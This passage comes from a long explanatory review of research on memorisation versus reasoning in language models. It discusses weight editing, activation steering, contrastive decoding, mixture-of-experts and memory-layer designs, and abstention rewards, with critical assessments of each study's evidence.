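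The activations give better evidence for the curvature account. Before deleting the flat components, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly each task engaged them. Recited text engaged them about 1.6 times as strongly as a set of questions that came with a source text, and simple arithmetic also engaged them more than ordinary text did. These measurements roughly matched which abilities the deletion damaged.

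### The separation depends on the layer and the data

Bernstein and colleagues tested the same idea on networks small enough that they could compute each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photos and 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. When they kept about 45 of the highest-curvature directions in the first layer, the network was nearly as accurate as before on photos but classified fewer than 30% of the noise images as it had in training. In the last layer, accuracy on photos and on noise rose together as they kept more directions.

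In another experiment, the researchers gave 10% of the photos wrong labels. High-curvature directions favoured the true labels when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled photos. When they included the mislabelled ones, the separation weakened in some layers and broke down for the network as a whole. This is a practical problem, because someone who wants to remove memorised errors may not know which labels are wrong.

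Their most relevant result for the balance hypothesis comes from a small transformer. Each prompt contained pairs of numbers generated by a hidden rule, and the model had to work out the rule and apply it to a new number. The model first learned to do this for rules it had never seen. Later it memorised the limited set of rules in its training data and got worse at new ones. Deleting the low-curvature directions from one of its MLP layers, which process each token separately, recovered about half of the lost performance without retraining. The general ability was therefore still in the weights, and memorisation had been interfering with it. The same edit to an attention layer only made performance worse.

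Researchers also disagree about which layers matter most for recited text. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced how training updates affected memorised passages in the Pythia models. They found that the lower layers were the most involved, and they could stop the final model reciting by changing a small set of influential parameters, mostly in those layers. Merullo and colleagues had edited layers about three quarters of the way up. The findings are compatible if recitation depends on a series of steps across layers, since disrupting any step could stop it. Merullo and colleagues also chose their layers by trying many combinations, which identifies a good place to intervene but not necessarily where the text is stored.

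Eichin and colleagues compared memorised passages that appeared more than five times in the training data with rarer ones. Updates from the rest of the data tended to undo the memorisation of the frequent passages, which may be why the model needed repeated exposure to them, but had little effect on the rare ones.

### A direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at activations instead of weights. They gave four families of open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, questions that need reasoning and questions that need memory. At each layer $l$, they recorded the activations $h^{(l)}(x)$ at the last token of question $x$ and subtracted one average from the other:

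$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{x \in D_R} h^{(l)}(x) - \frac{1}{|D_M|}\sum_{x \in D_M} h^{(l)}(x)$$

where $D_R$ is the set of reasoning questions and $D_M$ the set of memory questions. The result is a direction that points from typical memory questions towards typical reasoning questions. To steer the model, they added a multiple of it to the activations:

$$h'^{(l)}(x) = h^{(l)}(x) + \alpha\, r^{(l)}$$

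For example, if the average activations are (5, 2) for reasoning questions and (1, 2) for memory questions, the direction is (4, 0). With $\alpha = 0.1$, steering adds 0.4 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model towards memory.

The two kinds of question separated clearly along this direction in all the models. Steering each kind of question towards its own side also raised accuracy on most tests. Gemma 2 9B improved from 29.2% to 44.7% on reasoning questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and Llama 3 8B improved from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K. But in ten of the 24 combinations of model and test, accuracy rose by about one point or not at all.

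It is less certain what the direction represents, because of how the researchers labelled the questions. They labelled whole datasets of school maths problems as reasoning and whole datasets of factual questions as memory. For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o gave each question a score from 0 to 1, and those above 0.5 counted as reasoning. The researchers told it to add 0.5 if the question contained numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step, so a question with a number and one calculation would score 0.8. A legal question in the instructions scored only 0.35, even though it was described there as requiring several steps of reasoning. The direction may therefore partly separate questions with numbers from questions without them.

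Hong and colleagues define memorisation as doing badly on altered versions of familiar problems. They tested for it with GSM-Symbolic, which contains GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. Pushing the models away from reasoning reduced their performance more on the altered problems than on the originals, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that the models had partly memorised the originals. But the altered problems tend to have larger numbers, so anything that disrupts calculation might reduce performance on them more.

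### Steering questions the model got wrong

Some questions were labelled as one type but had activations typical of the other. One was how fast a sound wave with frequency 4*f* travels through air if a wave with frequency *f* travels at speed *v*. The answer is *v*, because the speed of sound in air does not depend on frequency. GPT-4o had labelled this a memory question, but Llama 3 8B's activations placed it with the reasoning questions, and the model reasoned its way to the wrong answer, *v*/4. After the researchers steered it towards memory, it answered correctly. The model seems to have reasoned where it should have recalled a fact.

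Hong and colleagues collected 184 such misplaced questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly. They steered the model towards the side that matched each question's label, and accuracy rose from 0 to 21% (about 39 questions). They suggest that some reasoning errors come from using the wrong ability rather than from missing knowledge.

However, accuracy can only go up on questions chosen because the model got them wrong. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so a model that replaced each wrong answer with a random one of the other nine would get 11% right. A push in a random direction could do better, because the right answer may often have been the model's second choice. If the push changed half the answers and a third of the new ones were right, accuracy would rise to 17%. Hong and colleagues do not report the accuracy after a random push of the same size, so it is unclear how much of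 the 21% depends on their direction.

The 184 questions also cannot show how many right answers the same steering would make wrong. The tests on full question sets are more convincing here because they count losses as well as gains. A gain of 15 points is unlikely to be chance, but a comparison with steering in random directions would help show whether the gain has anything to do with reasoning.

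### The direction changes with further training

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested whether such a direction survives reinforcement learning. The study compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version further trained on GSM8K, using 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions roughly matched for length.

In both versions, a single direction separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the direction differed between them. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.45 across the layers. A direction computed before training may therefore be a poor guide to the trained model, even though the two groups can still be separated there.

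Nabi did not compare these changes with changes in unrelated directions. The model's activations shifted a lot overall, especially in the later layers, so the changes may not have been specific to reasoning. Nabi also found that a simple classifier could sort 96% of the questions correctly from their words alone. The near-perfect separation may therefore be due in large part to the difference in vocabulary between maths problems and trivia.

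### Neurons that favour one answer or the other

*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing nearly identical prompts. In one task, the model reads that Rose is an eagle, Rose is crimson and Vicky is an eagle, and has to say what colour Vicky is. The context implies crimson, but the training data had associated Vicky with another colour, such as red. Answering "crimson" therefore shows that the model is reasoning, and answering "red" shows that it is recalling.

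In the other task, the model adds four numbers. In training, whenever the third and fourth numbers formed one of ten particular pairs, a meaningless code replaced the sum. When one of these pairs appears in a new problem, the model can either recall the code or work out the sum.

The researchers stopped training when the models gave both kinds of answer. They then looked for prompts where a harmless change, such as swapping the first two numbers, made the model switch from one kind to the other. By comparing its activations on the two versions, they found the neurons whose activity differed most. To steer the model, they shifted these neurons:

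$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\rho_i) \cdot |d_i|$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $d_i$ is the average difference in that activation between the two kinds of answer, $\rho_i$ is the activation's correlation with the intended kind, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the intervention made Llama 3.2 3B switch to the intended kind of answer.

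| Task | Neurons taken from | Recall to reasoning | Reasoning to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Same task | 65.9 | 50.9 |
| Colours | Addition | 65.9 | 22.8 |
| Addition | Same task | 92.3 | 66.7 |
| Addition | Colours | 15.4 | 9.3 |

The neurons also worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model again with a different random seed, though mostly less well. They transferred poorly between tasks, except that neurons from the addition task did steer the model towards reasoning on the colour task. This suggests that the network has no single switch between memory and reasoning, because neurons controlling such a switch should have worked on both tasks.

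Huang and colleagues included a random control, in which they shifted the same number of randomly chosen neurons. None of the outputs was the intended kind of answer or the other kind, so the random shifts had apparently broken the model. These shifts could be as large as the largest targeted shift, which was probably too strong for most neurons. A fairer control would disturb the model about as much as the targeted shifts did and leave it able to answer.

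### Memorised errors that depend on a rule

*Reason to Rote* suggests that memory and reasoning are not fully separate even in small models. One of its experiments trained a four-layer transformer on four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. For 3012 + 2473, for example, the training data gave 7143 instead of 5485.

Early in training, the model answered these problems correctly, although it had seen only wrong answers to them, because it had learned to add before it memorised the exceptions. Later it gave the wrong answers it had seen, but signs of the correct ones remained in its activations. When the researchers converted the activations of an intermediate layer directly into an answer, the first digit was correct about half the time and matched the memorised answer about 10% of the time. By the final layer, the memorised digit had replaced the correct one almost every time.

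The researchers also identified the model's circuits, the sets of internal connections that are enough to reproduce nearly all of a behaviour. For two-hop questions, such as who is the crush of Adam's mentor, the circuit for working out answers appeared to lie inside the circuit for giving memorised wrong ones. To check this, they removed the information about the bridge (here, the mentor's name) from the activations. This substantially reduced the probability of the memorised answers as well as the correct ones. A model that had simply linked the question to a wrong answer would not have needed the mentor's name.

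These models needed the rule to produce memorised errors, but they could lose most of those errors and still apply the rule. The addition model had memorised the answer to 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. On that sum, one neuron that was important for the error had an activation of 2.07 before the model memorised it and 0.18 afterwards, though its response to most other sums changed little. When the researchers restored the earlier activations across a layer, the model largely stopped giving memorised answers and still added new numbers correctly.

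This explains how a model can memorise noise without losing a general skill. A wrong sum is an exception to a rule the model has already learned, so the model can store the error as a small correction to the rule's answer. The explanation may not apply to facts such as birthdays, because no rule gives an approximate birthday for the model to correct.

### Is arithmetic memory or reasoning?

Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic relies on some of the same weights as recited text, while Hong and colleagues classify arithmetic as reasoning. These claims do not contradict each other, because the first concerns which weights arithmetic uses and the second concerns what kind of task it is.

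The curvature method finds weights that few training examples use. These weights may hold a memorised passage or a rule that applies only to certain sums. Hong and colleagues' direction distinguishes kinds of question, and the labels used to find it class questions with numbers and calculations as reasoning. The sheep problem can therefore count as reasoning under those labels even if the model uses rarely used weights for the final sum.

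If memorisation means storing information that no general rule would supply, neither method settles whether a model's arithmetic is memorisation or generalisation. A model that correctly adds numbers it has never seen together is generalising, even if it rarely uses the weights involved. But it could also have stored the answers to small sums. There are only 8,100 additions of two two-digit numbers, and storing all their answers would take about 61,000 bits, a tiny fraction of what a 7-billion-parameter model can hold. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the study by Goodfire, the company behind it, compares this to the multiplication tables that people learn by heart.

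Merullo and colleagues also speculate that arithmetic may suffer because it needs precise calculation. A small disturbance can turn 260 into 220, while a model can often follow an argument or pick the right option without being so exact. One way to test this would be to disturb the weights by the same amount in random directions. If arithmetic still suffered more than logic, its need for precision would be a likely explanation. Another useful test would be to give the model sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 81 million of these, so the training data is unlikely to contain most of them, and a model that gets new ones right probably isn't recalling the answers.

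### What a probe can show about cause

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but the model may not use that information to produce its answer, and the information may not be what the researchers think it is. Nabi's probe, for example, could have been detecting the vocabulary of maths problems.

High accuracy can also reflect how researchers made the labels. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect recited text in Pythia 1B and reported 99.9% accuracy. To get enough training data, Slonski had labelled millions of tokens by the activation of one neuron that seemed to respond to memorised text, so the 99.9% mostly measures how well the probes could reproduce labels based on that neuron. An earlier step provides better evidence, because there a single neuron separated 10,000 hand-labelled tokens with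 99% accuracy. Slonski had paired each memorised text in that step with an unfamiliar one of the same kind, such as another speech, so style alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Interventions, such as the experiments on features for familiar names, are better evidence of cause, but their effects may come from disturbing the network in general. *Reason to Rote* controlled for this by comparing the effect of removing the bridge from the activations with that of removing random directions. Its probes had shown that the bridge was present, and the intervention showed that the memorised answers depended on it.

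An intervention can also show that a feature affects an answer without showing that it caused the original error. If steering towards reasoning corrects a mistake, the model may have been relying on memory, or the steering may have compensated for another weakness. The largest model in these experiments had 9 billion parameters, and none was a 2026 frontier model, so it is unknown whether the same directions or neurons would explain the errors of current systems.

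## Can training or design shift the balance, and do errors fall?

If an error comes from a wrong balance between memorisation and generalisation, shifting the balance should reduce that error and leave most other errors unchanged. A remedy that reduces every kind of error may be more useful, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Other remedies don't shift the balance. For example, giving a model a missing fact helps regardless of why the model lacked it.

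### Comparing two predictions

Contrastive decoding changes how a model picks its next token without changing its weights. The model predicts the next token twice, once from the full prompt and once with part of the prompt removed, and the method favours tokens that are more likely when that part is included.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the law of overshadowing, designed a version called CoDA. In one of their examples, Qwen-Chat named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, when they asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. CoDA masks the words of a prompt one at a time to find one that the model is neglecting, here "African". It then scores each candidate token $y$ by comparing the full prompt $X$ with the masked prompt $X'$:

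$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

Suppose the model gives Bengio a probability of 50% and a suitable African researcher 20%. With "African" masked, the probabilities are 60% and 2%. Ordinary decoding picks Bengio. But including "African" multiplies Bengio's probability by 0.83 and the other researcher's by 10, so CoDA picks the other researcher. CoDA considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability. Otherwise it could pick an absurd word whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million.

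The paper's headline gains are 27.9 percentage points on overshadowed facts, 13.1 on MemoTrap and 18.3 on NQ-Swap. Each is the largest gain for its dataset across two models and several tasks. The 27.9-point gain came from Mistral-7B, which went from 21.6% to 49.5%. The table shows Llama-2-7B's accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | CoDA |
|---|---|---|
| Overshadowed facts, random tokens | 20.8 | 46.8 |
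| Overshadowed facts, event times | 41.4 | 65.0 |
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8 | 41.9 |
| MemoTrap, history of science | 33.4 | 38.9 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| Natural Questions (general facts) | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 56.0 | 56.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.7 | 41.2 |

Roughly as the hypothesis predicts, accuracy rose most where something familiar competed with the prompt and changed by about 2 points or less on the ordinary tests, falling slightly on two of them. CoDA adds no information, so many of the corrected answers must have been available to the model already.

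However, the same results would appear if models neglected part of a prompt for another reason, such as a short word getting little attention in a long question. CoDA also recovered less as the common pattern became more dominant. The models may have stored some rare facts too weakly for CoDA to amplify.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, applied the same idea to whole passages. In their example, a passage says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that Argentina has won it twice. Their method, context-aware decoding, compares the prediction with the passage $c$ to the prediction from the question $x$ alone:

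$$\tilde p(y) \propto p(y \mid c, x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives the passage more influence. Suppose the model gives "two" 50% and "three" 40% with the passage, and 80% and 5% without it. With $\alpha = 1$, the new weights are 0.5 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.31 for "two" and 0.4 × 0.4/0.05 = 3.2 for "three", so "three" becomes about ten times as likely as "two".

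The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the change. The last column uses the original Natural Questions passages, which contain the true answer.

| Model | MemoTrap | NQ-Swap | Original passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 → 50.6 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| OPT-30B | 28.4 → 41.0 | 14.7 → 29.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 37.1 → 57.3 | 16.1 → 36.8 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 82.0 → 88.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

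LLaMA-30B gained 28 points on passages altered to contradict the usual answer and 10 on the original passages. Stored knowledge should rarely conflict with the original passages, so the 10-point gain probably reflects a general improvement in using the text. The gain was larger on altered passages, as the hypothesis predicts. Larger OPT models also gained more on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap, which is consistent with Ortu and colleagues' finding that larger models rely on recall more often.

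With context-aware decoding, FLAN-T5 got worse on the original passages, and Shi and colleagues think this is because it had trained on that dataset. The method also needs two predictions for every token. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) says that such methods often cannot adapt to how much attention the context deserves. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) cites two later attempts to solve this problem, AdaCAD and a "no-worse" version of context-aware decoding.

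The model also becomes more likely to repeat errors in the passage. The answers NQ-Swap counts as correct are false, so a model that scores well on it will also repeat false statements from an unreliable document.

### Retrieval

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to store every fact. This should help whether a fact was missing from the training data, too rare for the model to store, or overshadowed by a more common one, so its success is not evidence for one of these explanations over the others. Retrieval does little for problems like the car-wash question, where the model already has the facts.

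Supplying the right text can be very effective, as it was when the TrapQA questions came with profiles of both scientists. But the researchers chose those profiles themselves. A real system may retrieve the wrong passage, or return so much text that the model misses the right one.

Retrieval supplies facts that a model would otherwise have to memorise, but the model can still ignore the retrieved passage and give a familiar answer instead. With ordinary decoding, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer to only 9.6% of NQ-Swap questions, while FLAN-T5-11B did so for 73.0%.

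### Adding experts

Another approach is to give the model more capacity to store facts. In a mixture-of-experts model, several small networks called experts replace each MLP layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A model with 64 experts that uses two per token can store far more than a standard ("dense") model that does the same amount of computation.

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) found that adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model mostly improves recall. Models were trained to memorise phone books of random names and numbers. The largest phone book a model could learn depended on its total parameters, not on its active parameters (those used for each token). A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many parameters. But adding experts helped little when models had to find the shortest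 path between two points in a new network, and accuracy on that task depended on active parameters.

They also proved a version of this for one-layer transformers. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a model with $K$ experts can memorise arbitrary labels for $n$ random sequences using

$$\text{active parameters} \approx \frac{n}{K} + Km$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions that represent each token. With a million sequences, 100 dimensions and 100 experts, it needs about 20,000 active parameters, while a dense model needs about a million. By contrast, if the model is too narrow, no number of experts will let it solve a simple problem about paths in a network.

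The results were similar for models trained on about 65 billion tokens of real text. Total parameters predicted accuracy on factual questions, while active parameters mattered more for common sense and mathematics. Adding experts improved reasoning only a little, but generally did not make it worse. This finding counts against a simple trade-off between memorisation and reasoning. Mixture-of-experts models reasoned worse than dense models of the same total size, but they used fewer parameters for each token.

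Jelassi and colleagues compared models' accuracy on maths problems from the training data with their accuracy on new ones. Above 159 million parameters, the gap was wider for mixture-of-experts models. The researchers see this as a sign that memorisation may be harming reasoning. But the gap would also widen if a model did better on familiar problems and no worse on new ones.

### Separate stores for facts

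Memory layers give a model a store designed for lookup. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) replaced some of a transformer's MLP layers with a table of up to 64 million entries. Each entry has a key and a value, both learned in training. For each token, the model finds the keys most similar to its current activations and combines their values.

A 1.3-billion-parameter model with memory layers scored 42.9 on TriviaQA, compared with 31.5 for a mixture-of-experts model of about the same total size and computation. The gain was smaller on HotpotQA, which involves combining facts (16.7 compared with 15.2). The memory layers share one table, so in principle the model could look up a second fact after finding the first, as the looped network could. But in an 8-billion-parameter model, memory layers raised the HotpotQA score by only 0.8 points. Replacing more than three layers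 with memory made the model worse, so it still needed ordinary layers.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram, which uses a simpler address, the last two or three tokens, to look up an entry in a large table. A gate then sets how much of that entry to use, based on the context so far. The gate tends to open at the end of names and stock phrases, such as "Alexander the Great".

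The researchers removed some experts from a 27-billion-parameter model and moved their parameters to a lookup table, keeping total size and computation the same. The table below compares this design with memory layers. The 8-billion-parameter comparison is less fair because the memory added 64 billion parameters.

| Test | Dense 8B | With memory layers | Experts only, 27B | With Engram, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
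| TriviaQA (general facts) | 63.6 | 68.2 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.7 | 63.0 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.5 | 79.8 | 71.9 | 73.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.9 | 31.7 | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 44.2 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 48.2 |

Memory layers helped most with facts and slightly lowered two other scores. Engram improved every score in the table, but its gains on facts were surprisingly small. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which both test facts, compared with 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 2.4 on MATH.

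Yet the table held many of the model's facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched it off, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. Switching off a component that a model trained with also disrupts the model, but that alone would not explain why factual performance fell so much more. The table seems to have stored facts that the rest of the network would otherwise have stored.

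Cheng and colleagues think reasoning improved because the table saved computation. An ordinary model may need about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to a particular person. With Engram, the activations at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it, which leaves more layers for other work. On this account, recall and reasoning compete for layers, which is a different problem from a model recalling an answer when it should have reasoned.

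Too much memory also hurt performance. The table worked best with 20–25% of the parameters that are idle on any one token, and the benefit had disappeared by about 60%. Engram improved results on facts, reasoning, programming and some long-document tasks together, so its success is weak evidence for the balance hypothesis. The factual tests for both designs also counted only correct answers, so they do not show whether the models became more likely to abstain instead of guessing.

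### Isolating memorised text

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried from the start of training to keep word-for-word memorisation separate from general ability. They had found that removing memorised text after training damaged general ability, especially when the text was ordinary prose instead of random tokens.

One training method keeps some neurons active for every document and activates others, called sinks, only for particular documents. A repeated document always activates the same sinks. The shared neurons keep learning what documents have in common, but later documents tend to overwrite the details of any single one. Those details last longer in the sinks because few other documents activate them. After training, researchers switch the sinks off.

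They tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on web text and repeated children's stories. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The loss on new stories was about the same as with ordinary training.

The models did not become better at predicting new stories, as they should have if memorising the repeated stories had been holding back general learning. The small transformer, by contrast, regained some general ability after researchers deleted its low-curvature directions. At least for repeated text, memorisation does not seem to have hindered generalisation.

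The usual way to reduce recitation is to delete duplicates from the training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that this generally also improves generalisation. But in the 360-million-parameter experiment, showing each story only once made the model worse at new stories, because stories were a small part of the data and repetition gave them more weight. Sinks preserved this benefit of repetition.

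The method needs labels that identify repeated documents, and it worked less well when half of the labels were inconsistent. Smaller models also lost more of their general ability than larger ones. Ghosal and colleagues measured recitation and loss but not factual accuracy, and a fact found in only one document might disappear when the sinks are removed.

### Predicting when removing a shortcut will help

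Removing a shortcut is only worthwhile if the model relies on it. A 2026 workshop study, Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a way to check in advance. It fits one probe for the correct label and another for the shortcut, then measures how closely their directions align:

$$\text{alignment} = |\cos(w_{\text{label}}, w_{\text{shortcut}})|$$

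As in Nabi's comparison of directions, 0 means perpendicular and 1 means fully aligned.

Singh fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B on data where a shortcut gave the right answer 99% of the time. In one set of film reviews, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, a speaker tag revealed the label. In the third dataset, MNLI, the shortcut was word overlap. Singh then added a penalty for alignment during training. The table shows percentage accuracy on tests where the shortcut no longer helped.

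| Shortcut | Llama, ordinary | Llama, penalty | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 69.6 | 79.6 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Speaker tag | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| Word overlap | 80.2 | 90.2 | 81.3 | 91.3 |

The penalty helped with capital letters, where the alignment had been 0.28 and 0.23, but not with the speaker tag, where it had been below 0.01. Accuracy on tests with the shortcut hardly changed. This selective effect would support a shortcut explanation, as would the gains from memorisation-aware training on misleading backgrounds.

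But the evidence is weak. All four gains come from a single random seed, and all are exactly 10.0 points, which is a surprising coincidence. The speaker tag also did harm despite its low alignment. Llama scored 14 points lower when this shortcut was unavailable, almost as large a drop as with word overlap. Giving more weight to examples that a first model got wrong raised Llama's accuracy in that setting from 86.0% to 88.1%, so reducing reliance on the tag may have been worthwhile.

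### Rewarding abstention

Developers can also train a model to abstain when it is unsure. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times. It answers correctly once, answers wrongly five times and replies "I don't know" twice. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, the average is 0.125. GRPO, a training method that compares attempts with one another, then discourages abstentions and wrong answers equally, because both score 0.125 below the average.

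If each wrong answer loses 1 point instead, the average becomes −0.5. An abstention scores 0, which is 0.5 above the average, so training reinforces it. On an easier question with six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.625, so training discourages abstaining. The same reward can therefore teach a model to answer when it is usually right and abstain when it is usually wrong.

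Such a reward should reduce invented facts whether the model is unsure because of missing data, limited capacity or overshadowing, so its success would not show which of these caused the errors. The model would also withhold some correct answers, as leading models did when they abstained after giving inconsistent answers.

Rewarding a model for abstaining helps only if the model can distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones. That is harder when a common pattern makes the model as confident in a guess as in a memorised fact, as with the invented people whose surnames predicted their birthplaces.
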